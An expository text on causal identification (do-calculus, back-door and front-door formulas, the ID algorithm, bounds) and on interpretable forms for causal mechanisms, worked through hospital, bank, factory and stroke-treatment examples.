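Once a modeller has chosen a causal graph, they can fit a model along its arrows and use it to predict the result of any intervention. The model will always output a number, but the data do not always determine that number. It may instead depend on what the fitting procedure assumed about unmeasured variables, and the output alone does not show whether it does.

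A question is *identifiable* if it has a single answer in all models that fit the available data and the stated assumptions. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, writes this as a condition on pairs of models:

if P(M₁) = P(M₂), then Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

A question is identifiable if any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy the assumptions and give the same distribution P of the measured variables also give the same answer Q to the question. Finding two models that satisfy the assumptions and give the same P but different Q is therefore enough to show that the question is not identifiable.

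*Do-calculus* is a set of three rules for showing that an intervention question is identifiable. A person or a program, not the model, applies the rules to the graph before anyone relies on the model's answers. This step needs no data. If the rules turn P(y | do(x)) into an expression without "do", the data can supply every term in it.

### When every variable is measured

If nobody has left out a common cause, no calculus is needed, because the deletion rule for causal Bayesian networks gives the answer:

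P(v | do(x)) = product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except X

This holds for combinations of values in which X equals x, and all other combinations get probability 0. The formula is the *truncated factorisation*, which statisticians also call the g-formula. Summing it over the variables that don't matter to the question leaves the distribution of the outcome. For the hospital, that means averaging the recovery rates over severity:

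P(R=1 | do(T=1)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(R=1 | do(T=0)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

Treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.15, although the raw recovery rates, 0.58 for treated patients and 0.70 for untreated patients, suggest that treatment lowers it by 0.12. The raw rate for treated patients gives severe cases a weight of 0.8, their share among the treated, instead of 0.5.

Shpitser and Pearl (2012) point out in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* that every intervention question is identifiable in this way if there are no hidden common causes. They also require the chosen value of X to have a probability above zero for every combination of its parents' values, which is easy to overlook. If doctors had treated every severe patient, the hospital would have no data on severe untreated patients from which to estimate the 0.3 in the calculation.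 A regression would still produce an estimate by extrapolating from other patients.

### Blocked and open paths

When some variables are hidden, the truncated factorisation calls for tables that nobody can fill in. The analyst then has to work out which paths in the graph carry the association between two measured variables. A path is any sequence of arrows that links them, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables Z *blocks* a path if at least one of these holds:

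- The path contains a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, and B is in Z.
- The path contains a collider A → B ← C, and neither B nor anything that B affects, directly or indirectly, is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it *d-separates* them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph. The condition about what B affects matters in practice. In the shop example, advertising and weather become correlated on crowded days and also on days with high sales, because visitors affect sales.

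A *back-door path* from X to Y is one that begins with an arrow into X. Such paths carry confounding, since the effects of X leave along the arrows out of it. If a set Z contains nothing that X affects, and blocks every back-door path from X to Y, then

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

This is *back-door adjustment*. The hospital's graph has one back-door path, T ← S → R, and conditioning on severity blocks it, so the adjustment gives the average already calculated.

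Back-door adjustment can sometimes work without measuring the confounder itself. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. Nobody records the resistance, but nearly all resistant people have hypertension and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug mostly to people with hypertension, and it helps resistant people and harms the others. The survival rate is 0.74 among people who took the drug and 0.32 among people who did not. Yet the rate would be 0.25 if everyone took it and 0.40 if no one did.

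Adjusting for hypertension blocks the back-door path drug ← hypertension ← resistance → survival. Among people who take the drug, everyone with hypertension survives and about 1.6 per cent of the others do. Hypertension affects 23.75 per cent of the population, so the adjustment gives a survival probability of 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016, or about 0.25. This calculation gives the correct answer without any data on resistance.

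Adjusting for too many variables can do as much harm as adjusting for too few. In *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions*, Freni, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) construct a chain T → M → Y in which setting T to 1 moves the average of Y from 0 to 1. Another variable, C, is the sum of T, Y and some noise. An analyst who adjusts for C would estimate the average of Y at T = 1 as −1/3 and conclude that raising T lowers Y. The graph rules out adjusting for C, because T affects C and C is a collider between T and Y. The analyst could not have seen this from a table of correlations, since C correlates strongly with both T and Y.

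### The three rules of do-calculus

Some effects are identifiable even though no measured variables block the back-door paths. Do-calculus covers these cases too. Each of its rules permits one change to an expression if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in a graph with certain arrows removed. X, Y, Z and W can be single variables or sets, and X or W can be empty.

- Rule 1 adds or drops an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w). The d-separation must hold in the graph without the arrows into X.
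- Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w). It must hold in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
- Rule 3 adds or drops an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w). It must hold in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into Z, except that any member of Z which still affects W, once the arrows into X have gone, keeps its incoming arrows.

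Under rule 2, we can treat seeing Z as setting it if X and W block every connection between Z and Y that comes from confounding. Those are the only connections left after removing the arrows out of Z. Under rule 3, setting Z makes no difference to Y if X and W block every connection that runs through the effects of Z, which are the only ones left after removing the arrows into Z.

The exception in rule 3 prevents us from wrongly dropping do(t) when we condition on an effect of the treatment. Suppose a drug has no effect on recovery, hidden severity affects both treatment and recovery, and a blood test W shows whether a patient took the drug. If the hospital assigns the drug regardless of severity, a positive test gives no information about severity. If doctors choose it based on severity, a positive test suggests a severe case and a worse outlook. P(r | do(t), w) and P(r | w) therefore differ,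 even though the drug has no effect on recovery.

*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) shows that rule 1 of the do-calculus is redundant. Whenever its condition holds, rule 2 can turn the observation z into the action do(z), and rule 3 can then remove the action.

### Deriving the front-door formula

Now suppose the hospital never recorded severity, so nobody can block the path T ← S → R. It did test each patient for antibodies (M = 1 if present). Assume that the treatment works only by producing antibodies, and that severity affects antibodies only through the treatment. The graph is then T → M → R, with severity as a hidden common cause of T and R.

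The derivation follows the seven steps that Freni and colleagues give, with a check of the graph at each use of a rule.

1. Ordinary probability splits the question by antibody status: P(r | do(t)) = sum over m of P(r | do(t), m) × P(m | do(t)).
2. Rule 2 turns P(m | do(t)) into P(m | t). Without the arrows out of T, the only path from T to M is T ← S → R ← M, and the collider R blocks it.
3. Rule 2, used in reverse, turns P(r | do(t), m) into P(r | do(t), do(m)). Without the arrows into T and out of M, no path joins M and R.
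4. Rule 3 drops do(t), which leaves P(r | do(m)). Without the arrows into T and M, no path joins T and R.
5. Ordinary probability splits P(r | do(m)) by the treatment that patients actually had, written t′: it equals the sum over t′ of P(r | do(m), t′) × P(t′ | do(m)).
6. Rule 3 turns P(t′ | do(m)) into P(t′). Without the arrows into M, the only path from M to T is M → R ← S → T, and the collider R blocks it.
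7. Rule 2 turns P(r | do(m), t′) into P(r | m, t′). Without the arrows out of M, the only path is M ← T ← S → R, and T blocks it.

Putting the pieces together gives the *front-door formula*:

P(r | do(t)) = sum over m of P(m | t) × [sum over t′ of P(r | m, t′) × P(t′)]

Every term is now an ordinary probability that the hospital can estimate from its records. In effect, the formula multiplies the effect of treatment on antibodies by the effect of antibodies on recovery. It calculates the second effect by back-door adjustment for treatment.

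Suppose antibodies appear in 75 per cent of treated patients and 25 per cent of untreated ones, with the recovery rates below. These figures are consistent with the overall rates of 0.58 and 0.70.

| Group | Recovery with antibodies | Recovery without antibodies |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Untreated | 0.88 | 0.64 |

Half the patients were treated, so the inner sum is 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.775 with antibodies and 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.475 without. The outer sum then gives

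P(R=1 | do(T=1)) = 0.75 × 0.775 + 0.25 × 0.475 = 0.70

P(R=1 | do(T=0)) = 0.25 × 0.775 + 0.75 × 0.475 = 0.55

These are the same answers as before, from records that do not mention severity.

The derivation depends on two strong assumptions. If the treatment also helped in some way that bypassed antibodies, there would be an arrow T → R, and we could no longer use rule 3 to drop do(t) in step 4. If severe illness suppressed antibodies, the path T ← S → M would be open and step 2 would fail. Both problems are likely in medicine, so a modeller would need good biological reasons to leave out the arrows T → R and S → M.

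### A graph for which no formula exists

Removing the antibody test as well leaves a variable X that affects Y, and a hidden common cause U of both. Two models show that no formula can work for this graph. In both, a fair coin toss sets U to 0 or 1, and X = U. In model A, Y is set to the value of X with probability 0.9 and to the value of U with probability 0.1. In model B, these two probabilities are swapped.

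| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What the records show | Y always equals X; each is 1 half the time | Y always equals X; each is 1 half the time |
| Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

We cannot tell the models apart from the records, because X and U are always equal until someone intervenes. Once someone sets X to 1, U is still 0 half the time, and in those cases Y's value depends on which of them it copies. X has an effect of 0.9 in model A and 0.1 in model B. Any formula that uses only the observed distribution must give the same number for both, so it must be wrong for at least one. Even if Y didn't match X perfectly, but flipped at random once in a hundred cases so that every combination of values occurred, the models would still give different effects.

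The hospital would be in this position if it had recorded only treatment and recovery. Its 1,000 records would fit equally well with the original model, in which treatment helps by 0.15, and with one in which severity doesn't affect recovery and treatment harms by 0.12.

### The ID algorithm

Do-calculus doesn't specify when to use each rule, so failing to find a derivation doesn't prove that none exists. The *ID algorithm*, which Shpitser and Pearl published in 2006, building on work by Jin Tian, can prove this. It takes a graph in which dashed two-headed arrows represent hidden common causes and returns either a formula or a failure, which means that no derivation exists.

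The algorithm relies on *c-components*, which are groups of variables connected to each other by two-headed arrows. A variable with no such arrow is a group by itself. The observed distribution splits into one factor per group, so the algorithm can work on the groups separately. Each time it runs, it carries out the first of these seven lines that applies:

1. If there is no intervention left, sum the unwanted variables out of the distribution and stop.
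2. If some variables do not affect the outcome, even indirectly, drop them and start again.
3. If some variables do not affect the outcome once X is set, add them to the intervention, which changes nothing, and start again.
4. If the graph without X has several c-components, solve each one separately, multiply the results and sum over the variables that are not part of the question.
5. If the whole graph is a single c-component, report failure.
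6. If the component that remains without X is also a c-component of the whole graph, write its factor as a product of conditional probabilities and stop.
7. If it is only part of a larger c-component, keep that larger component, treat everything outside it as fixed, and start again.

Removing T from the antibody graph leaves no two-headed arrow between M and R, so line 4 splits the problem in two. For M, line 2 drops R and line 6 returns P(m | t). For R, line 7 holds M fixed and keeps the component that contains T and R. T now has no route to R, so line 2 sums it out and line 1 returns the inner sum of the front-door formula. Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer trace the same example in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* (2026) and prove that the algorithm makes at most 3 + k(n + 1) calls, where n is the number of variables and k, the number of branches, is smaller than n, so the check stays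 feasible on large graphs. On the graph with only X, Y and a hidden common cause, the algorithm stops at line 5.

Two teams proved in 2006 that no method can do better than this algorithm without further assumptions. Shpitser and Pearl showed that whenever the algorithm fails, the graph contains a structure called a *hedge*, which consists of two nested sets of confounded variables, only the larger of which includes a variable that the intervention fixes. For any hedge, they construct two models that agree on the observed data but disagree on the intervention, as models A and B do. Huang and Valtorta started from a different complete algorithm and showed that each of its steps follows from rules 2 and 3 and ordinary probability. So if the three rules cannot remove "do" from an expression, no other method can remove it using the same graph and data.

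This completeness concerns methods that assume nothing about the shape of the equations. Stronger assumptions can identify more effects. Suppose every equation is linear and a measured variable Z affects Y only through X and shares no hidden cause with Y. Then the effect of X on Y is the covariance of Z and Y divided by the covariance of Z and X, even if X and Y share a hidden cause. Completeness also does not remove ordinary statistical error, because the proofs assume that the analyst knows the observed distribution exactly. In the neural version of identification, Xia and colleagues likewise treat deciding whether an answer exists and estimating it from a finite sample as separate tasks.

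Pearl wrote in 2012 that these results close the chapter on identifying causal effects without assumptions about the equations. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) reports that the algorithm is correct but the hedge test Shpitser had published with Pearl is wrong as stated. According to that test, an effect is identifiable only if there is no hedge for any smaller version of the question. Shpitser gives a graph in which the data determine the effect of setting A₁ and A₂ together but not of setting A₂ alone, because setting A₁ as well blocks the path from another confounded variable to the outcome. Someone using the published test would wrongly conclude that the data can't determine the joint effect. The corrected test looks for a hedge only for the original question.

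A modeller may want to check a formula that came from, for example, a colleague, a software package or an older version of the graph. Freni and colleagues point out that the ID algorithm cannot always tell them whether the formula is right, because it returns one correct formula and there may be others. If the hospital had recorded both severity and antibodies, ID would return back-door adjustment for severity, but the front-door formula would be equally correct. Searching for a do-calculus derivation of the formula may not give an answer either, because the search may run forever when none exists. Freni and colleagues instead generate random models that fit the graph and compare the formula's result with the true effect in each. One disagreement proves the formula wrong, but repeated agreement supports it only for the family of models from which they drew.

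Medical predictions often require the effect of a treatment for patients with a given test result, P(y | do(x), w). Shpitser and Pearl extend the algorithm and its completeness proof to these questions. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) does the same for counterfactuals.

### What "almost never" means

All of these methods take the graph as an input. Without a graph, observational data are almost never enough to answer every intervention question, and interventional data are almost never enough to answer every counterfactual one. This follows from the *causal hierarchy theorem* of Bareinboim and colleagues, which treats observational, interventional and counterfactual questions as three layers, from lowest to highest. A higher layer *collapses* to a lower one for a given SCM if every SCM that matches that SCM on the lower layer also matches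 it on the higher one, so data from the lower layer would answer every question on the higher layer. The theorem states that the SCMs for which any such collapse happens form a set of measure zero.

Measure generalises length, area and volume. A diagonal line across a square contains infinitely many points but has no area, so a dart thrown at random at the square has probability zero of hitting it. In Xia and colleagues' version for neural networks, the measure is ordinary volume over a suitable numerical encoding of SCMs. "Almost never" means that an SCM drawn at random from this space has probability zero of being an exception.

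The theorem doesn't give the probability that any particular system is an exception, because hospitals and markets are not random draws from a space of models. It also concerns whole layers rather than single questions, so for a typical SCM, observational data leave at least one intervention question open but may settle others. Most importantly, the theorem applies to data with no causal assumptions, whereas the hospital's two formulas use a graph. Bareinboim and colleagues connect the result with Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out".

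### When the effect is not identifiable

If the check fails, the modeller's simplest option is often to record another variable. The hospital could answer its question by recording severity or, under stronger assumptions, antibodies. The algorithm can test either plan on the graph before anyone collects the data.

If no further variable is available, the data may still limit the answer to a range. Suppose the hospital recorded only treatment and recovery. Of its 500 treated patients, 290 recovered, and they would also have recovered if everyone had been treated. An unknown number of the 500 untreated patients, from 0 to 500, would have recovered with treatment. The recovery rate if everyone were treated is therefore between 0.29 and 0.79. The same reasoning gives 0.35 to 0.85 if no one were treated, so the effect of treatment lies between −0.56 and +0.44.

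Such *bounds* are valid but wide. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, a range obtained this way always has a width of 1 and includes zero. Further assumptions narrow it. If doctors are sure that the treatment never prevents a recovery, at least 640 patients would recover if everyone were treated and at most 640 if no one were. The effect then lies between 0 and 0.44, but the doctors have assumed its direction.

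*Sensitivity analysis* asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Let g be the gap between the shares of severe cases among treated and untreated patients, and suppose that severity lowers the chance of recovery by d, with or without treatment. Then

effect of treatment = −0.12 + g × d

A doctor who believes that g is about 0.6 can conclude that the treatment helps if d is more than 0.2. In the original table, severity lowers recovery by 0.4 among treated patients and by 0.5 among untreated ones. Using the average, 0.45, for g gives the correct effect of 0.15. The method gives doctors specific values to debate, but the treatment and recovery records provide no evidence for those values, so the result is only as reliable as the outside knowledge behind them.

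An experiment gives the most direct answer. Random assignment replaces the mechanism for T with a coin toss unrelated to anything else about the patient. This removes every back-door path, including those through variables nobody has thought of. But Gendron and colleagues point out that trials are expensive, that giving people a drug with a high death rate would be unethical, and that a country cannot be its own control group when it changes its economic policy.

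An existing experiment can sometimes answer the question. Pearl considers applying the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people are older on average. If the cities differ only in their age distributions, weighting the trial's result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population gives the effect in New York. Similarly, a trial at the hospital that reported results by severity could inform another hospital where 90 per cent of cases are severe. The effect there would be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19, provided nothing else differed. *Identification Methods With Arbitrary Interventional Distributions as Inputs* (2020) gives general algorithms for deciding whether a collection of experiments and passive data determines an effect.

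If none of this is possible, the model should give no answer. Developers have to build this in deliberately, because a fitted model will produce a number even when the question is unidentifiable. With the records of X and Y above, training might produce model A or model B depending on the random starting point. Software that runs the ID algorithm first can withhold an answer and show the user the hedge, which identifies the hidden common causes responsible. It can still answer other questions from the same graph, such as how likely a patient is to recover given that her doctor chose to treat her.

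## Writing mechanisms that people can read

Even when the data can answer a question, the modeller has to choose a form for each mechanism. An arrow from income to savings shows only that savings depend on income. The mechanism specifies how, and readers can check it only if they can follow it. More flexible forms suit more kinds of data but are usually harder to read.

### Probability tables

The hospital's mechanism for recovery is a table with four rows, one for each combination of severity and treatment. The rows can hold any four probabilities, so the table assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship. A doctor can find a patient's row and compare the probability with her own experience.

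However, readers have to find the pattern in a table themselves. They have to subtract one row from another to learn that treatment helps severe cases more than mild ones, and each further yes-or-no cause doubles the number of rows. A modeller also has to group variables such as age into bands, so the table may not distinguish a patient of 61 from one of 69.

### Linear equations

A linear equation needs only one number per arrow. Suppose a bank describes its customers' income X, savings M and credit score Y with two equations:

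M = 0.5X + U_M

Y = 0.7M + 0.4X + U_Y

Income and the two background terms are independent of one another. The *direct effect* of income on the score is 0.4, the amount by which the score rises if income rises by 1 while savings stay the same. Income also works through savings. Raising it by 1 raises savings by 0.5, and each unit of savings raises the score by 0.7, so this path adds 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The *total effect* is 0.4 + 0.35 = 0.75. Putting the first equation into the second gives the same answer:

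Y = 0.7(0.5X + U_M) + 0.4X + U_Y = 0.75X + 0.7U_M + U_Y

In any linear model without cycles, the total effect of one variable on another is the sum of the effects along every directed path from the first to the second, where the effect along a path is the product of its coefficients. Chen and Pearl survey path-tracing rules of this kind in *Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling*, and researchers can apply these rules even to very complex models.

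An analyst who regresses the score on both income and savings will get a coefficient of 0.4 for income. This coefficient leaves out the effect that income has by raising savings, because the regression compares people who have different incomes but equal savings. If the bank wants to know the total effect of a pay rise on a customer's score, the analyst should regress the score on income alone, which gives 0.75.

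Even the estimate of the direct effect is correct only if savings and the score have no hidden common cause. Suppose thrifty people save more and pay their bills on time, and nobody has measured thrift. If U_Y is on average 0.2 higher when U_M is 1 higher, the regression on both variables gives 0.9 for savings and 0.3 for income, instead of 0.7 and 0.4. The coefficient for savings includes some of the effect of thrift. The coefficient for income is too low because, among people with equal savings, those with higher incomes tend to be less thrifty. The regression on income alone still gives 0.75.

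A structural equation also has a causal direction, from the variables on the right to the one on the left. An analyst can rearrange the second equation as M = (Y − 0.4X − U_Y) / 0.7, but raising a customer's score by hand would not increase her savings.

A linear equation has a constant slope, so it misses any change in the size of an input's effect. In the bank's model, an extra 1 of income adds as much to a rich customer's score as to a poor one's. A modeller may accept this limitation to keep the equation readable, as De Felice and colleagues did in their concept models. They do not claim to have found the true functions. A neural network sets their coefficients separately for each input, so the user can read the equation for one photograph but cannot see how the network computed the coefficients.

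Explicit coefficients can also explain a result, such as how much of a customer's score came from her savings. *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)* (Zečević, Dhami and Kersting, 2026) proposes deriving such explanations from an SCM's parameters and mechanisms. The paper contrasts this with language models, which often give fluent explanations that do not match how the data arose.

### Unmeasured variables in structural equation models

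A structural equation model can use unmeasured variables to correct for measurement error. Suppose income has variance 1 and the background terms U_M and U_Y have variances 0.75 and 0.07, so that all three variables in the bank's model have variance 1. The bank relies on customers to report their savings, and the reports contain random errors with variance 0.25. A regression of the score on income and *reported* savings gives coefficients of about 0.49 for income and 0.53 for savings. The errors weaken the link between reported savings and the score, so the regression attributes part of the effect of savings to income.

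An SEM can treat true savings as an unmeasured variable that affects several reports. If the bank asks each customer twice, each set of reports has a variance of 1.25, but the covariance between them is only 1, because only true savings affect both. The difference of 0.25 is the variance of the errors, and with it the model can recover the coefficients 0.4 and 0.7. This works only if the two errors are independent. If some customers hide the same account both times, the correction will be too small.

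Researchers also use unmeasured variables to represent things they can't measure directly, such as a person's caution with money. Suppose the answers to three survey questions correlate at 0.56 (first and second), 0.48 (first and third) and 0.42 (second and third). If caution is the answers' only common cause, each correlation is the product of two coefficients, one for each answer. The only positive coefficients that fit are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

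The model now has a variable that a reader can discuss and that can have arrows to savings or the score. But the researcher chose the label "caution". The same correlations could appear if respondents were all trying to impress the interviewer, and a reader who trusted the label would then misinterpret every arrow from that variable.

### Why a good fit does not confirm the arrows

Researchers usually judge an SEM by how closely the correlations it implies match those in the data. With the variances above, the bank's model implies a correlation of 0.5 between income and savings, 0.75 between income and the score, and 0.9 between savings and the score. Suppose instead that savings affect income, perhaps because they earn interest.

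| | Income affects savings | Savings affect income |
|---|---|---|
| First equation | M = 0.5X + U_M | X = 0.5M + U_X |
| Second equation | Y = 0.7M + 0.4X + U_Y | Y = 0.7M + 0.4X + U_Y |
| Implied correlations | 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 | 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 |
| Effect on the score of raising income by 1 | 0.75 | 0.4 |

The two models fit equally well but predict different effects from a pay rise. In the second model, the coefficient of 0.4 is the total effect, because income no longer affects savings.

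Either model can fit any data perfectly, because each has three coefficients and three variances to set, and only three variances and three correlations to match. Fit can be tested only when the modeller leaves something out. Without the arrow from income to the score, the first model would imply a correlation of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 between them, and the actual correlation of 0.75 would refute it. If the actual correlation had been 0.45, the model would have fitted, but so would the model with both remaining arrows reversed.

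Good fit therefore supports the choice to leave out the missing arrows more than it supports the arrows in the diagram. *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models* (Bollen and Pearl, 2012) lists as a myth the idea that these models aim to establish causes from associations alone. Researchers add causal assumptions to the associations, and a test of fit can sometimes reject those assumptions.

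### Curves and formulas

The curves in a generalised additive model (GAM) can show changes in slope that a linear equation cannot. For the bank, the curve for income might rise steeply at low incomes and then flatten. But simple additive models assume that the curve for income is the same whatever the customer's savings are. Adding joint effects of two variables makes the model more flexible, but the reader then has to interpret a surface for each pair.

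Whether a model needs an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure effects. In the hospital example, treatment changes the probability of recovery by different amounts in severe and mild cases. But it has nearly the same effect on the odds of recovery (the chance of recovering divided by the chance of not recovering), multiplying them by 2.33 in severe cases and 2.25 in mild ones. A model that adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds can therefore almost do without an interaction, but its readers have to think in odds, which many people find harder than percentages.

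*Symbolic regression* searches for a formula instead of fitting one whose form is fixed in advance. The modeller supplies building blocks such as addition, multiplication, logarithms and sines, and the program looks for a short expression that fits the data well. Since it cannot try every combination, it typically starts with many candidate formulas, keeps the better ones and recombines them. When this works, the reader gets an equation that could appear in a textbook. With many variables or nested operations, the result can be as hard to follow as a black box.

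### Zapata Gonzalez's simulated factory

Zapata Gonzalez tested these forms on a simulated factory whose equations he had written. Each record gives a production batch's size, material properties, number of workers, productivity index and energy consumption. Only batch size and productivity affect energy directly. Size also affects the number of workers, which has no effect on energy. The equations include linear, sinusoidal, logarithmic and interaction terms.

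He trained six kinds of model on 8,000 batches: linear regression, a GAM, symbolic regression, a small neural network, and two methods that combine many decision trees (random forest and XGBoost). He built two versions of each. The all-variables version predicts energy from the other four variables at once, and the graph-based version predicts each variable from its direct causes.

Zapata Gonzalez then tested both versions on 8,000 new batches and asked how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units, written do(size=300). As in the shop example, only the graph-based version recalculated the variables that the change affected. The table gives the *weighted absolute percentage error*, which is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the true values.

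| Model | Ordinary test, all variables | Ordinary test, graph-based | do(size=300), all variables | do(size=300), graph-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | 0.75% | 0.14% | 42.35% | 0.34% |
| GAM | 0.22% | 0.15% | 10.22% | 0.41% |
| Linear regression | 0.74% | 9.50% | 41.47% | 6.19% |
| Neural network | 2.01% | 12.64% | 42.26% | 0.60% |
| XGBoost | 3.43% | 3.55% | 11.50% | 0.74% |
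| Random forest | 7.81% | 7.64% | 8.66% | 0.68% |

On the ordinary test, neither version was consistently better. Under the intervention, even the worst graph-based model had a smaller error than the best all-variables model. In Zapata Gonzalez's figures, four of the graph-based models did better under the intervention than on the ordinary test, although he writes that every model did worse. Fixing the batch size may have made the task easier for those four, because they had to be accurate at only one size.

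The all-variables models went wrong because they relied on the number of workers. Larger batches use more energy and need more workers, so the number of workers predicts energy use well, but not when someone sets the batch size directly and leaves the recorded number of workers unchanged. The formula from symbolic regression contained only productivity and the number of workers, so setting batch size to 300 could not change its prediction, and its error rose from 0.75 to 42 per cent.

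A readable form can help people catch this mistake, because an engineer who saw the formula might well ask why batch size was missing. The later SHAP explanation of XGBoost would have given less warning. It ranked batch size as the model's most important input, yet the model's error under the intervention was still 11.5 per cent. With the graph, symbolic regression recovered nearly all the terms in the true equations, and the GAM's curves became simpler.

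The comparison somewhat favors the graph-based models because Zapata Gonzalez did not test a single flexible model that predicts energy from batch size and material alone. Nothing in the factory affects batch size, so such a model could also have answered the question, just as the regression on income alone gives the right total effect. An analyst would still need causal knowledge to choose those two inputs, but would not need a separate mechanism for every variable to answer this one question.

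A second experiment used four published simulated datasets, two with 4 variables and two with 9, each with 4,000 training cases and a known graph. On the ordinary test, the graph-based version had a median error 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points higher for four of the six kinds of model. The gap was larger for linear regression, whose median error was 35.1 per cent with the graph and 29.8 per cent without it. Symbolic regression did slightly better with the graph.

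Under interventions, using the graph lowered the errors of all six by 6 to 9 points, from 112–116 per cent with all variables to 104–109 per cent. Forecasting zero every time would score exactly 100 per cent on this measure, so none of these models would be a sound basis for a decision. The GAM, at 104.7 per cent, did almost as well as the best model, a neural network at 104.1, so in this experiment choosing a readable model added little error.

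Zapata Gonzalez gave the models the true graph in both experiments and did not examine what would happen if the graph were wrong. He discussed readability without testing it with users, and noted that some people may find even these forms difficult. He did not attempt counterfactuals, which would have required modelling the background terms as well.

### Choosing a form for each arrow

A modeller may want a single coefficient for one cause and a curve for another. Sick and Dürr (2025), in *Interpretable Neural Causal Models with TRAM-DAGs*, let the modeller decide this arrow by arrow. TRAM stands for transformation model, a type of regression that predicts a variable's whole distribution, and a DAG is a directed acyclic graph, the usual name for a causal graph without cycles. Each variable has its own equation for the probability that it is at or below a value x:

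P(X ≤ x | parents) = F(h(x | parents)), where F(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function h starts from a baseline curve that rises with x. Each parent can then enter in one of three ways:

- A *linear shift* adds β times the parent's value to the baseline.
- A *complex shift* adds a curve γ of the parent's value, which the reader can plot.
- A *complex intercept* lets the parent reshape the baseline itself. This can represent any distribution, but the reader loses the simple coefficient or curve.

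With a linear shift, raising the parent by 1 while the other parents stay the same multiplies the odds that X is at or below any given threshold by e^β. A positive β therefore makes low values of X more likely, so the sign is easy to misread.

Sick and Dürr recommend choosing the most readable form that does not lose too much predictive fit on separate test data. In one simulation, the true coefficients were 2, −0.2 and 0.3, and the fitted ones were 1.98, −0.21 and 0.26. In another, an estimated coefficient of 2.05 implied that raising the cause by 1 would multiply the odds by about 7.8. When they simulated this intervention with 40,000 cases, the odds rose by a factor of 7.7.

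They also claim that this reading of a coefficient holds when an intervention changes the other parents too. That is not true in general. In the bank's model, raising income also changes savings, so the score rises by 0.75 instead of 0.4. Their check could not reveal the problem because the variable they examined had only one parent.

Herzog, Dürr and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models*, applied the method to real patients to compare usual care with thrombectomy, in which doctors remove a blood clot from an artery in the brain. They fitted the model to the records of 1,275 patients at five European centres, where doctors had chosen the treatment. They then used it to predict outcomes for the 500 patients of MR CLEAN, a trial that had assigned treatment at random. A good outcome meant little or no disability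 after three months. The model used curves for age and stroke severity, and linear shifts for treatment and earlier disability.

| | Good outcome without thrombectomy | Good outcome with thrombectomy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 38.3% | 49.1% | 10.8 points |
| Trial's result | 19.1% | 32.6% | 13.5 points |

The predicted effect falls within the trial's 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, which runs from 5.1 to 21.9 points. This is stronger evidence than a simulation can give, because the model had not used the trial's outcomes. Among patients who had thrombectomy, those with higher predicted chances also did better.

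But the predicted chance of a good outcome without thrombectomy was twice the true one. Herzog and colleagues call this "slightly over-optimistic", which understates the error, and suggest that differences between the two groups of patients may explain it. The error also makes the agreement on the average effect look closer than it is. Going by these averages, thrombectomy multiplies the odds of a good outcome by about 1.55 in the model and about 2.05 in the trial. Applied to the trial's actual rate of good outcomes without thrombectomy, 19.1 per cent, the model's factor would give a gain of only about 8 percentage points.

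The readable form also limits what the model can show about individual patients. Treatment enters through a single linear shift, so it multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. As Herzog and colleagues acknowledge, this forces every estimated benefit to be positive. Any two patients with the same chance of a good outcome without thrombectomy also get the same estimated benefit. The model could not have identified a group of patients whom the treatment harms, even if the records contained one. Herzog and colleagues chose the simple term following published advice for medium-sized datasets, and they hope to try more flexible terms with more data.

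### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A *Kolmogorov–Arnold network* (KAN) builds complicated functions out of curves of one variable. It takes its name from a theorem that any continuous function of several variables can take the form

f(x) = sum over k of Φₖ( sum over q of φₖ,q(x_q) )

where every Φ and φ is a curve with a single input. Multiplication, for example, needs only sums and squares: xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². A KAN with no hidden layers simply adds up one curve per input, like a GAM. Each further layer can capture more interactions, but the reader then has to interpret curves of sums of other curves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI systems, notes that KANs currently cost more to train than standard neural networks.

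Almodóvar, Elizo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold causal generative models*, use one such network for each mechanism in a causal graph. They prefer the fewest layers that fit well, remove connections that matter little, and replace the remaining curves with simple formulas. After each step they check that the model still fits. On a real cardiovascular dataset, this gave the following mechanism for cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart:

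P(ischemia) = F(0.055 age² + 0.173 age + 0.031 BMI² + 0.114 BMI + 0.046 pressure² + 0.155 pressure + 0.743 diabetes − 1.871)

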